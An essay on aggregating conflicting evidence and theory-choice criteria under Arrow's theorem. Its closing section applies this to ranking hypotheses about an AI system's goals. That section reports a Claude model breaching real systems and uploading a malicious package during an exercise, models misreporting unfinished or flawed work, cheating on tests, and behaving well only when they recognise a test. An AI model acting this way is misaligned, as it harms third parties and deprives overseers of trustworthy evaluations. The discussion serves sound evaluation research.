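One way to measure the simplicity of a statistical model is to count its adjustable parameters. But in the 1940s biologists debated whether genes consist of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any parameters to count. Fruitfulness is even harder to measure. One might say that Lavoisier's theory of oxygen was more fruitful than Priestley's theory of phlogiston, but it would be meaningless to say that the difference in fruitfulness was greater than that between Aristotle's and Oresme's theories of motion.

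Stegenga also objects that Okasha's two examples leave out most of Kuhn's criteria. The Akaike criterion covers only fit and simplicity, and only for models of noisy data. The Bayesian rule uses prior probabilities and likelihoods, so scope and fruitfulness can enter only by affecting those. Some rule would then have to turn the criteria into probabilities, and Stegenga argues that Arrow's theorem would apply to that step too, which is correct if the criteria supply only rankings. The examples do show that a method can weigh several conflicting criteria and still avoid the impossibility, and Okasha replies that this was their purpose, not to defend Kuhn's list.

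Okasha has the stronger argument on two smaller points. Stegenga says that nobody can measure how much simpler a two-parameter model is than Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Okasha answers that nobody has to choose between them, because they are not rivals.

Stegenga and Okasha also disagree about how to measure fit. Scientists often add up the squares of a theory's errors. Stegenga calls this entirely conventional, since fourth powers would do just as well, and takes it as a sign that numerical measures of different criteria are not comparable. Okasha replies that this exaggerates how arbitrary squares are, and that the choice of measure is a separate matter from which rescalings it permits. The choice also matters just as much to someone who uses only rankings. Suppose one theory misses each of three measurements by 2 units, while another misses one by 3 and gets the others exactly right.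 The second theory fits better by the sum of squares (9 against 12), but the first fits better by the sum of fourth powers (48 against 81). Using only rankings would not settle which theory fits better, but knowing how the errors are distributed might. If they are normally distributed with the same spread, the theory with the smaller sum of squares has the higher likelihood.

Stegenga's most important argument is about *mixed scales*. Suppose that fit has a numerical scale but fruitfulness has only a ranking. He argues that to compare them, we must put them on the same scale. Since we cannot derive numbers from a ranking, the only non-arbitrary way to do this is to turn the numbers into a ranking. A single ordinal criterion would then force us to treat all the others as ordinal too.

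Okasha answers that separate ratio scales are enough if no score is negative. This refutes the general claim but does not cover a criterion that supplies only a ranking. For that case, Okasha mentions two papers on mixed scales, one by Khmelnitskaya and one by Khmelnitskaya and Weymark, and suggests that their results could carry over to theory choice.

Okasha sees "little real disagreement" with Stegenga about how often the numerical escape is available. Both accept that it works for some scientific choices and not for others. They differ mainly in emphasis, though Stegenga adds that an escape that works only sometimes is not general unless we give up unrestricted domain. Lehtinen makes the opposite complaint, that the conditions on a rule must be acceptable in all circumstances, including those where the modes of evidence supply more than rankings.

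A rule could meet both demands by using whatever information each case provides. When the modes are independent and their likelihoods are known, it would multiply the likelihoods. When the modes supply only rankings, it would need another method, which would violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. The theorem would then apply only to cases of the second kind, however common they are.

### When one mode has numbers and another has a ranking

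Mixed scales are common in evidence too. In the 2009 paper on robustness, Stegenga complained that the results of different kinds of experiment come in different "languages". In his example, experiments on mice may suggest one quantity and a mathematical model twice that quantity, while clinical experience suggests only that something happens sometimes. Lehtinen quotes this passage with approval and thinks that this, far more than cycles, is the real difficulty in combining evidence. He doubts that any theorem could show which rules suit such a mixture.

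The results that Okasha mentions support Stegenga. Hedden and Nebel give a version of Khmelnitskaya's theorem, which divides the modes into two or more groups. Each group has an ordinal, cardinal or ratio scale, and scores from different groups are not comparable. The rule for combining the scores must accept all real-valued scores, assess each hypothesis only by its own scores, satisfy unanimity and continuity, and give the same ranking when scores are rescaled in permitted ways. Under these conditions, one group's scores determine the whole ranking, and the other groups' scores do not even break ties.

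A small example shows why it is hard to balance numbers against a ranking. Suppose mode 1 supplies likelihoods, known up to a common factor, and mode 2 supplies only a ranking. It seems reasonable to follow mode 1 when it favours one hypothesis over another by at least 10 to 1, and mode 2 otherwise. Now suppose mode 1 gives likelihoods of 0.02 for contact, 0.10 for droplet and 0.50 for airborne spread, and mode 2 ranks the routes in the opposite order.

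- Mode 1 favours droplet over contact by only 5 to 1, so the rule follows mode 2 and puts contact above droplet.
- It favours airborne over droplet by 5 to 1 as well, so the rule puts droplet above airborne.
- It favours airborne over contact by 25 to 1, so the rule puts airborne above contact.

This is a cycle, and changing the threshold does not help. If a ratio of 5 to 1 is not enough to overcome mode 2, transitivity implies that 25 to 1 is not enough either, nor 625 to 1, and so on without limit. Unanimity ensures that a larger ratio never does worse than a smaller one. So if a rule treats all hypotheses alike and ranks each pair using only that pair's scores, either mode 1 prevails in every disagreement or mode 2 does, which makes one of them a dictator. This argument does not assume continuity.

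Khmelnitskaya's theorem does not cover absolute scales, on which the numbers have a fixed meaning. If mode 1 has such a scale, a rule can rank every hypothesis on one side of a cut-off ahead of every hypothesis on the other, then use mode 2 to order the hypotheses within each group. Neither mode is then a dictator, and no cycle can occur. This rule might suit a count of parameters, where a scientist could put all models with more than ten at the bottom. It does not suit likelihoods, because adding the result of an irrelevant coin toss to the data halves them all and could push a hypothesis below the cut-off.

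One could also give up continuity. Hedden and Nebel describe a rule for two groups of scores. It first compares the options' lowest scores in one group, then breaks ties by their totals in the other group, then breaks any remaining ties by their second-lowest scores in the first group, and so on. Neither group always prevails, but the slightest difference in the lowest scores outweighs any difference in the totals, which Hedden and Nebel consider too extreme for most purposes.

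They also doubt that comparability can avoid the impossibility result. They argue that different people's well-being is at least the same kind of thing, whereas comparing how much someone knows with how much pleasure they feel seems nonsensical. Kuhn's criteria face the same difficulty, since simplicity and scope are different properties of a theory. Modes of evidence are in a better position, because a likelihood ratio of 5 means the same whether it comes from ferrets or from a seat map, provided that the investigators have worked it out correctly. For evidence, the problem is mostly obtaining the ratios, while for theory choice it may be unclear what a common measure would mean.

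Later work on theory choice has challenged the numerical escape. *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* offers new proofs of Arrow's theorem for criteria measured on any combination of scales, and concludes that scientists could avoid the impossibility only by drawing implausibly fine distinctions between amounts of a virtue. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* lists a 2022 paper by Cristina Sagrafena among the criticisms of Okasha's solution. As its title indicates, Sagrafena's paper proposes two ways to escape the impossibility in large-scale choices based on Kuhn's criteria.

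### Whether p values measure evidence

Many studies report a *p value*, which people treat as the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no effect, is true. In *No evidence amalgamation without evidence measurement*, Vieland and Chang (2018) ask whether p values from different studies can be combined into a measure of the total evidence. They consider only the easiest case, in which several studies of the same size and design address the same question.

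Their test is the general measurement principle that the inputs and output of a method of combination must be on the same scale, and that this scale must have a meaningful interpretation in terms of what is being measured. To find the total length of several metal rods, we can add their lengths. Adding their weights gives a correct total weight, but we can work out their total length from it only if we know how weight and length are related for each rod.

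Vieland and Chang illustrate the problem with two studies of 40 people each, which estimate the correlation between the same two variables. The first finds a correlation of 0.5 (p = 0.002) and the second finds 0.1 (p = 0.527). Multiplying the p values gives about 0.001. A product of p values can never be larger than the smallest of them, so under this method no further study could weaken the case against the null hypothesis.

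There are two standard ways to do better. The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out how the product behaves when the null hypothesis is true, and so how to turn it back into a p value. With two studies, the formula comes to

$$p = q\,(1 - \ln q),$$

where $q$ is the product, and the result is 0.008. The more popular method averages the two correlations, which gives 0.3, and then calculates a p value for a study of 80 people with that result. This comes to 0.007.

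The gap is small here but can be larger. If the second study had found a correlation of −0.1 instead of 0.1, its p value would have been the same, because the calculation ignores the sign. Fisher's method would still give 0.008, but the averaging method would give 0.074, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Vieland and Chang are more troubled that both methods give a combined value larger than 0.002, as if the second study had weakened the case against the null hypothesis. It is hard to say whether it did, because the estimated correlation fell but the number of people doubled. Weak evidence for the same conclusion should add a little to the case. A matching blood type is much weaker evidence than a DNA match, but a jury that hears about the blood type after the DNA match does not become less confident. A p value of 0.527 could represent weak evidence against the null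 hypothesis or evidence in favour of it. The p value alone does not show which, because it is calculated without an alternative hypothesis.

Likelihood ratios do distinguish them. The table compares two possible values of the true correlation with zero, using the same normal approximation as the p values. Each entry is the probability of the result under that value divided by its probability under zero.

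| True correlation | First study | Second study | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.05 | 1.22 | 7.39 |
| 0.3 | 66.7 | 0.55 | 36.6 |

The second study strengthens the case for a correlation of 0.1 and weakens the case for 0.3. Whether it weakens the case against the null hypothesis therefore depends on the alternative. The combined figures are on the same scale as the separate ones, since multiplying two likelihood ratios gives the likelihood ratio for both results together.

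This satisfies the first half of the principle. Likelihood ratios may still not be the right measure of evidence, and Vieland and Chang regard the general problem of measuring evidence as unsolved. They note that likelihood ratios, p values and other candidates can lead to quite different conclusions, so these cannot all be measuring the same thing.

Their argument gives Stegenga some support, since it shows that a published number may be unfit for combination even when the studies are nearly identical. But it does not favour rankings. A p value describes how the data fit one hypothesis, not how two rivals compare, so an investigator who has only p values may be unable to rank the rivals. The correlations and sample sizes, however, were enough to calculate every figure in the table. In such cases, comparable numbers are missing only because of what the researchers chose to report.

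## Grades on a common scale and incomplete rankings

Investigators who cannot supply likelihoods may still be able to supply more than a ranking. An expert on animal experiments might report that the experiments strongly support spread by contact, moderately support spread by droplets, and do not support airborne spread. If the experts on every mode of evidence choose from the same list of grades, a rule can compare the grades from one mode with those from another.

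Suppose the grades are strong, moderate, weak and none, and the three influenza modes give these.

| | Contact | Droplet | Airborne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | strong | moderate | none |
| Mode 2 | none | strong | weak |
| Mode 3 | weak | none | moderate |
| Median | weak | moderate | weak |

The modes' rankings still form the original cycle. But each route now has a *median* grade (the middle one when its grades are put in order), and droplet has the best median.

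The median depends only on the order of the grades, so numbering them 3, 2, 1, 0 or 100, 5, 4, 0 makes no difference, as long as every mode uses the same numbers. In Sen's terms, the grades are ordinal but fully comparable. Ranking by the median therefore meets Arrow's conditions as Sen restated them. If every mode grades one hypothesis above another, the first has the higher median. The order of two hypotheses depends only on their own grades, and no single mode always determines the ranking.

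Arrow's own independence condition fails. Suppose the grade from mode 1 for droplet were weak instead of moderate, and the grades from mode 3 were strong for airborne and moderate for contact. Each mode's ranking would be unchanged, but contact's median grade would be moderate and the other two medians would be weak, so contact would win.

### Majority Judgment

Boyer-Kassem proposes using grades for theory choice, with Kuhn's criteria in place of modes, and points out that scientists already grade this way when they review grant applications. The proposed rule takes a grade for each theory on each criterion and should meet seven further conditions.

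- It accepts every combination of grades.
- The order in which one lists the criteria, with their weights, makes no difference.
- The order in which one lists the theories makes no difference.
- If theory A ranks at least as high as B, and one of A's grades then rises, A ranks strictly above B.
- It ranks every pair of theories.
- Its ranking is transitive.
- A ranks above B when a third theory is available if and only if A ranks above B when it is not.

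The last condition is stability rather than Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, though Boyer-Kassem gives it that name. A rule that uses only each theory's own grades meets it automatically. In practice, the scientist must also keep the grades of A and B fixed when a third theory is added. Someone who grades on a curve might lower A from Very Good to Good after seeing a much better theory, which could reverse the ranking of A and B.

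Infinitely many rules meet all these conditions, a result Boyer-Kassem takes from the work of Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki on voting. For example, a rule can assign points to each grade and average them. Boyer-Kassem objects that the points are arbitrary and that a single mistaken grade always changes the average.

He therefore considers a condition of *error-proofness*. If A ranks at least as high as B, then a criterion that grades B above A must not be able to raise B's overall measure or lower A's by changing its grades. This limits the damage from mistakes and from biased scientists who exaggerate. No rule meets this condition together with the others, but the median comes close, as the influenza grades show. Droplet ranks above contact overall, while mode 1 grades contact above droplet. Mode 1 already gives contact its best grade, and raising that grade would leave contact's median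 at weak. But if mode 1 mistakenly gave droplet a grade of none instead of moderate, droplet's median would fall to none and contact would rank first.

The condition becomes achievable if it applies only to *polarised* pairs, where the higher a criterion grades one theory, the lower it grades the other. (Contact and droplet are not polarised here, because mode 1 grades both higher than mode 3 does.) With this restriction, the only rule that meets all the conditions is *Majority Judgment*, which Balinski and Laraki developed for ranking wines and political candidates.

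Majority Judgment ranks theories by their median grades. If the medians tie, it compares the grades immediately on either side of the median, and then those further out. A theory ranks higher if these grades are better or, failing that, if they are closer together, which indicates more agreement. Boyer-Kassem illustrates this with grades that an astronomer might have given around 1600.

| | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
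|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency with accepted physics | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

Both theories have a median of Good. The other two grades are Good and Fair for Ptolemy, and Very Good and Bad for Copernicus. Ptolemy's are closer together however one numbers the grades, because Good and Fair both lie between Very Good and Bad, so his theory ranks higher. Boyer-Kassem counts the levels between the grades, which seems to require more than an ordinal scale, but the count is unnecessary.

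If simplicity has twice the weight of each other criterion, its grade counts twice. Ptolemy now has Good, Good, Fair and Fair, while Copernicus has Very Good, Very Good, Good and Bad. Copernicus wins because his middle two grades are better. Two astronomers who weight the criteria differently could therefore agree on every grade and still choose different theories, as Kuhn held. Majority Judgment specifies how to combine the grades but not how to weight the criteria.

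Boyer-Kassem's practical reply to Morreau's objection about rigid criteria is that scientists need one rule for different theories and different lists of criteria. Unrestricted domain matters less here than in Okasha's argument. A rule that works for every combination of grades also works for a smaller domain, so Majority Judgment would still work there, and only the proof that no other rule is suitable would no longer hold.

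### What a median leaves out

Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, answer two criticisms from supporters of approval voting. The first is that Majority Judgment can reject a candidate who would beat each of the others in a majority vote. They consider this an advantage, because a majority can go wrong even with two candidates. The influenza grades support their view. Modes 1 and 3 both put contact above droplet, but droplet has the better set of grades (strong, moderate and none, against strong, weak and none for contact).

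The other criticism is the *no-show paradox*, in which a candidate loses because supporters turned up to vote. Balinski and Laraki reply that this is impossible in practice, though not in theory, and that it cannot happen with only three grades. Their reply is less reassuring for evidence, which comes from a handful of modes instead of thousands of voters. Suppose three modes grade contact strong, strong and none, and all three grade droplet moderate, so contact ranks first. A fourth mode then grades contact weak and droplet none. The middle two grades are now strong and weak for contact, and moderate and moderate for droplet. Droplet's are closer together, so adding a mode that favours contact moves droplet into first place.

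A median describes a typical grade, but evidence should accumulate. If mode 1 favours contact over droplet by 1,000 to 1, and two other independent modes each favour droplet by 2 to 1, the total evidence favours contact by 250 to 1, yet the median may well favour droplet. Because the median limits the effect of one extreme grade even when that grade is correct, Majority Judgment suits evidence only where extreme verdicts are usually mistakes. Boyer-Kassem himself recommends methods for combining probabilities when every criterion has a ratio scale.

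### Adding up verdicts

Gaertner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, keep the shared grades but turn them into numbers. They start with a committee that sorts research proposals into categories, then apply the same approach to theory choice. A scientist gives each theory one of five verdicts on each criterion, from "very high" (five points) to "insufficient" (one point), and the theory with the highest total wins. This rule satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to cardinal scores, including independence of irrelevant scores.

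The result depends heavily on the equal steps between verdicts. If Very Good, Good, Fair and Bad are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, Ptolemy and Copernicus tie at 8 points in the equal-weight example. If Bad is worth 0 instead, Ptolemy wins by 8 to 7, and if it is worth 1.5, Copernicus wins by 8.5 to 8.

The number of grades can also change the result. Gaertner and Wüthrich describe two scientists, Anna and Peter, who both rank one theory higher on the first criterion and its rival higher on the other two. Anna uses three grades. She puts the theories two steps apart on the first criterion and one step apart on each of the others, so they tie at 5 points. Peter uses only two grades, so every gap is one step and the rival wins 5 to 4. Gaertner and Wüthrich accept this disagreement as the kind of subjective difference Kuhn described. Majority Judgment would put the rival first for both scientists.

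Too few grades can also hide a ranking. If every mode slightly favours contact over droplet, but both routes get "moderate" from every mode, the grades show a tie despite the unanimous ranking. Gaertner and Wüthrich exclude this by requiring the scores to preserve each criterion's ranking. The scale then needs at least as many grades as there are hypotheses, because a mode may rank them all without ties.

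A panel grading evidence could avoid arbitrary points by basing them on the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours a hypothesis over some fixed reference hypothesis. It could give one point for a ratio between 1 and 10, two for 10 to 100, and three for 100 to 1,000. If the modes of evidence are independent, adding the points is then a rough way of multiplying the ratios. With three modes, the rounding leaves each hypothesis's combined ratio uncertain by a factor of up to 1,000, so a hypothesis that leads by one or two points may not be the better supported one.

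### Whether "strong" means the same for two methods

All these rules assume a shared scale. Gaertner and Wüthrich let the standards behind a verdict vary between criteria. A particle physicist might call a theory's accuracy high if its predictions match the data to a certain number of decimal places, and its simplicity high if its main equation has a neat solution. But both verdicts of "high" must stand for the same level on the scale. Gaertner and Wüthrich also take different people's grades at face value, because we normally can't tell whether one person's "good" is another's "very good".

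In the influenza example, the winner changed from droplet to contact when mode 1 graded droplet weak instead of moderate and mode 3 graded airborne strong and contact moderate. Both sets of grades could describe the same evidence if the experts on mode 1 were harsher in the second set and those on mode 3 were more generous. If each mode can use its own standard, grades are no longer comparable across modes and Arrow's theorem applies again.

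Specialists in one method can make their own grades consistent, but they can't judge how those grades compare with another method's. Whoever combines the evidence, such as the panel that writes a medical guideline, has to make that comparison. To do so, the panel needs past cases in which specialists used the methods to reach verdicts and the truth later became clear. Suppose it finds the following record.

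| | "Strong" for true hypotheses | "Strong" for false hypotheses | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal experiments | 12 of 20 | 2 of 40 | 12 |
| Clinical reports | 12 of 20 | 16 of 40 | 1.5 |

A "strong" verdict from the animal experiments favours a hypothesis by 12 to 1, while a "strong" verdict from the clinical reports favours it by only 1.5 to 1, so the panel should give the clinical verdict a lower grade. With records this good, the panel could use the ratios instead of grades. Grades are most useful when the records are poorer, because they require the panel to judge only which verdicts from different methods are about equally strong.

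Theory choice has no obvious equivalent of this check. Probably no historical record could show whether "very good" simplicity matches "very good" accuracy. A scientist could call them equal because one seems a fair trade for the other, but that judgment would describe the scientist's own priorities.

A panel whose members disagree about the grades has to make another choice. In Boyer-Kassem's example, three scientists grade a theory on three criteria.

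| | Scientist 1 | Scientist 2 | Scientist 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Criterion 2 | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Criterion 3 | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Median | Good | Good | Fair | |

Taking each of the three scientists' median grade, and then the median of those, gives the theory an overall grade of Good, but starting with the median grade on each of the three criteria gives Fair. A rival theory gets Fair by the first method and Good by the second, so the order of the two theories depends on the method. Boyer-Kassem recommends combining each scientist's grades first, because the scientists may understand the criteria differently. Starting with the criteria lets the group justify its decision criterion by criterion, but it makes sense only if everyone shares explicit definitions, as funding agencies often require of their reviewers.

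### Leaving some hypotheses unranked

Investigators can also keep the bare rankings and give up the demand that the overall ranking be complete. Seamus Bradley answers Okasha by weakening what scientific rationality requires, first in *Rational theory choice* (2013) and then more fully in *Constraints on rational theory choice* (2017). On his view, rationality excludes some theories but need not rank all those that remain. Bradley argues that this fits Kuhn's view, since two scientists can rationally choose different theories from those left. He also argues that assumptions about which theories are possible can make this weaker requirement more demanding.

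The simplest rule of this kind ranks A above B only if every mode does. It cannot produce a cycle, because if every mode ranks A above B and B above C, every mode also ranks A above C. It meets unanimity and independence, and no mode is a dictator, since any other mode can block its ranking by disagreeing.

An unranked pair is different from a tie. If two hypotheses have equal support, any further evidence for one of them should put it ahead. Two unranked hypotheses can remain unranked after such evidence, because the modes that disagreed before may still disagree.

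In the influenza cycle, there is no pair that all the modes rank the same way, so the rule ranks nothing. With three modes, three hypotheses and no ties, this happens in 102 of the 216 profiles. The rule ranks only some pairs in another 108 and gives a complete ordering in the remaining 6. Adding a mode can remove a ranking but never create one. With ten modes and all profiles equally likely, the chance that all ten rank a given pair the same way is 1 in 512.

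The rule does settle some historical cases. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, Newton's physics was better than the Cartesian physics of its day on every criterion one can think of, so scientists with very different priorities could all agree on it. Copernicus's theory was not better than Ptolemy's on every criterion.

Investigators who have numbers and some knowledge of the modes' reliability can do better by ranking A above B whenever A comes out higher under every admissible weighting. In the first influenza table of likelihoods, each mode's weight is the exponent that corrects its likelihoods. How many pairs they can rank depends on how far apart the weights might be.

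| Greatest possible ratio between two modes' weights | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | droplet, contact, airborne |
| 10 to 1 | droplet above airborne; contact unranked |
| No limit | nothing ranked |

With no limit on the weights, any mode could outweigh the others, so the rule again requires every mode to agree. Learning more about reliability can add comparisons to the ranking but not remove any. Investigators can also use the rule to see which comparisons still depend on that knowledge.

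Allowing gaps in the ordering of hypotheses helps only if investigators accept that sometimes no hypothesis will rank best. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) explains that Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to incomplete orderings, but that Pini and colleagues proved a version of it in 2009 for incomplete orderings that must have a highest or lowest element.

Transitivity can be weakened as well. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Richard Bradley (2015) argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, only *Suzumura consistent*. This means that no chain of preferences leads back to its starting point if any link in it is strict. Bradley proposes a rule for choosing from such preferences and proves that Suzumura consistency is exactly the condition that guarantees the rule leaves at least one option. The condition permits missing comparisons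 but excludes the influenza cycle, in which every majority preference is strict. Majority voting therefore violates even this weaker condition, and it can be kept only by taking Baumann's more radical step of accepting the cycle.

Whether an incomplete ranking is acceptable depends on the decision. Boyer-Kassem thinks a scientist deciding which theory to work on has to rank them, whereas a teacher can cover two theories and a funder can divide the money. For the teacher and the funder, he suggests applying Majority Judgment but setting its ranking aside when the leading theories excel on different criteria. Similarly, health officials who cannot rank contact against droplets can recommend precautions against both, unless they can afford only one.

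### Ambiguous criteria

*Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* also lists a 2019 paper by Marcoci and Nguyen among the possible solutions. They accept that Arrow's theorem applies once each criterion has supplied a ranking, but deny that each criterion supplies only one. Simplicity might mean few parameters, a low-order equation or easy calculations, and these can rank the same theories differently. Okasha would split simplicity into several criteria and count them all. Marcoci and Nguyen object that this turns rival readings of one criterion into separate criteria that every scientist has to accept.

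They instead let scientists revise their readings when the rankings conflict. Two readings count as close if they differ only in the order of a few pairs of theories. Theory choice is then rational enough if some rule meets two requirements. It must satisfy unrestricted domain, unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship, and for a sufficient share of profiles it must give an ordering for either the profile itself or a close one. Like the reply that rationality comes in degrees, this weakens the requirement that the output be an ordering.

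Swapping one pair of neighbouring theories can remove any cycle among three theories on three criteria. In 88% of profiles with five theories, majority voting gives an ordering after at most one swap. Allowing one swap on each of two criteria raises the figure to 94%, and allowing two swaps on each raises it to 100%.

Modes of evidence can also be ambiguous. The same experiment can rank contact first by likelihood and droplets first by the difference measure. But Marcoci and Nguyen justify revision by arguing that a cycle is a sign that the scientist has misinterpreted the criteria. This does not follow for evidence, because in both influenza tables of likelihoods the three modes can be entirely correct and still form a cycle, so there may be no mistaken reading to revise.

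Since the choice of swap determines the winner, a more cautious investigator would rank two hypotheses only if their order was the same on every permissible reading. If every single swap is permissible in the influenza cycle, this rule again leaves the three routes unranked.

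## Ranking rival hypotheses about an AI system's goals

A *goal hypothesis* is a claim about what objective a trained AI system's behaviour is directed at. Developers train a language model by rewarding some outputs more than others, rather than by writing goals into it, and several goals can lead to the same rewarded outputs. For example, a model that writes software might be trying to do what the user wants (G1), to please whoever grades its work (G2), or to raise a measured score, such as the number of automatic checks its programs pass (G3). On most tasks, all three goals would lead it to write a working program. They would lead to different behaviour only in unusual cases, such as when the checks contain a mistake or the grader can't see that part of the work is missing.

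Getting the hypothesis right matters most in situations that nobody has tested. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, point out that if an agent behaves as if it has a certain goal, we can make reasonable predictions about what it will do in new settings. They also derive limits on these predictions when behaviour is the only evidence.

Stegenga's theorem does not restrict what the hypotheses are about. If several kinds of test each rank the three goals, the theorem applies to those rankings as it does to rankings of influenza transmission routes.

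### Conflicting evidence about one model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated four incidents in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' computer systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

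This has at least two possible explanations. The model may have wanted to complete its exercise without harming anyone and wrongly believed that everything around it was simulated, or it may have been willing to do real harm to complete the exercise. The investigators used several methods, and the results did not all support the same explanation.

| Evidence | Result | Explanation it seems to favour |
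|---|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning | It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation | Mistake |
| Fresh copies of the model, shown single outputs from the incident | They were much more likely to take the outputs for signs of a real system | Willingness to harm |
| Reruns with clearer signs that the systems were real | The attack usually went on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous | Willingness to harm, within limits |
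| Follow-up questions | The answers were inconsistent, and admitted possible harm more readily when the model was told no outside observer would see them | Unclear |
| Measurements of the model's internal activity | Weak signs that its statements were more confident than its internal state | Willingness to harm, slightly |

In an earlier report, on July 30, Anthropic relied on the first row and concluded that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they took them for part of the simulation. In effect, it let one mode of evidence dictate the answer. Anthropic has since withdrawn that reading and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It found no sign of goals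 beyond the assigned task.

The reruns are probably the best evidence in the table, because they change only one thing. They also guard against reading too much into a single transcript. In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but when the investigators reran the episode from various points, it carried on attacking in most of the reruns. The original transcript alone would have looked like good evidence of a harmless goal.

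### A cycle of goals

Suppose developers run three tests on the software-writing model and need a rule for combining the evidence.

- In test 1 the user's request is ambiguous, and the model stops to ask what the user meant.
- In test 2 the model runs out of time with the work half done, and reports that it has finished.
- In test 3 the program is already as fast as the user asked for, and the model goes on making it faster.

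The table gives the likelihood of each result under each goal.

| | G1 (user) | G2 (grader) | G3 (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Test 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Test 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.050 | 0.128 | 0.024 |

The tests rank the goals in the order G1–G2–G3, G2–G3–G1 and G3–G1–G2. These rankings form the same cycle as in the influenza example, so majority voting gives no ordering and the Borda count gives a three-way tie. If the results are independent under each goal, the likelihoods put G2 first, and someone who began with equal probabilities should end up 63% confident in it.

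That verdict depends almost entirely on test 2, which favours G2 over G1 by 4 to 1. Suppose the developers got the figures for test 2 by running four versions of it with nearly the same wording and treating them as four independent results. If the four amount to one result, the correct likelihoods are the fourth roots of those in the table (an exponent of 0.25), and G1 leads G2 by about 1.1 to 1. G1 leads whenever the exponent on test 2 is below 0.32. If the developers had no idea of the exponents, they could use only the rankings, as in the earlier case of modes with unknown reliability.

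Arrow's theorem does not strictly apply to this example, because each test has only two possible results, and the Borda count meets all of Arrow's other conditions for such tests. The Borda count is still a poor rule here, because it returns a tie however strong or weak the individual results are. The developers lack information about strength, which is a problem whether or not there is an impossibility. If they repeat each test and record how often the model acts in a given way, more rankings become possible, and cycles can still occur.

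### Tests that the model recognises

Unanimity is safe when tests are independent under each hypothesis. The most obvious threat to this independence is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a whole set of tests can agree because of that recognition rather than because the hypothesis they favour is true.

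There is good evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it covered, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models contain the information, but it doesn't show that they act on it.

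Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes what models do is more mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. By contrast, the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Deleting passages about being tested made covert behaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common.

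These results may come from different models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described there as very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Some runs began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%.

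Test awareness can also shift behavior in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that detects a test may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. So evaluators cannot correct for awareness by slightly discounting every good result.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can produce a real violation of unanimity. Suppose an honest model passes each of twenty tests with probability 0.9, and fails only through ordinary mistakes. A second model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Because the tests are similar in style, it recognises either all of them or none. With probability 0.85 it recognises them all and passes every one. Otherwise it passes each with probability 0.2.

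| | Honest model | Test-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes one given test | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Passes all twenty | 0.12 | 0.85 |

Each passed test, taken alone, slightly favours the hypothesis that the model is honest over the hypothesis that it is test-aware. Twenty passes together favour the test-aware hypothesis by seven to one, because an honest model would probably have failed at least one test. A rule that respects unanimity must still rank the honest hypothesis first, and multiplying the twenty separate likelihood ratios gives the same ranking.

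The example is artificial, but real test records can also be suspiciously clean. When peralice and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 on their own set of tests, its cheating rate was close to zero on nearly all of them. peralice at first suspected that the few recorded cases were grading errors, but inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code.

One remedy is to make awareness of being tested part of the hypothesis. The developers then ask how probable twenty passes are for each combination of a goal and a belief about being tested, rather than just for an honest model. Within a combination, the tests may be independent again. This requires separate figures for aware and unaware behaviour, which peralice's added line begins to supply. Convincing a model that it is *not* in a test is harder than adding such a line. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition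 Drift in Language Models* mentions one approach, by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators often lack the access this requires.

Developers do not always report the information needed to rank hypotheses about a model's goals. Anthropic scored transcripts of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs, in the model's internal activity, that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found such signs in 43% of them, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this figure does not show how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The 43% is little cause for concern if the model would have done nearly the same thing anyway, but if it would have done the opposite,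 the audit is close to worthless as evidence about the model's goals.

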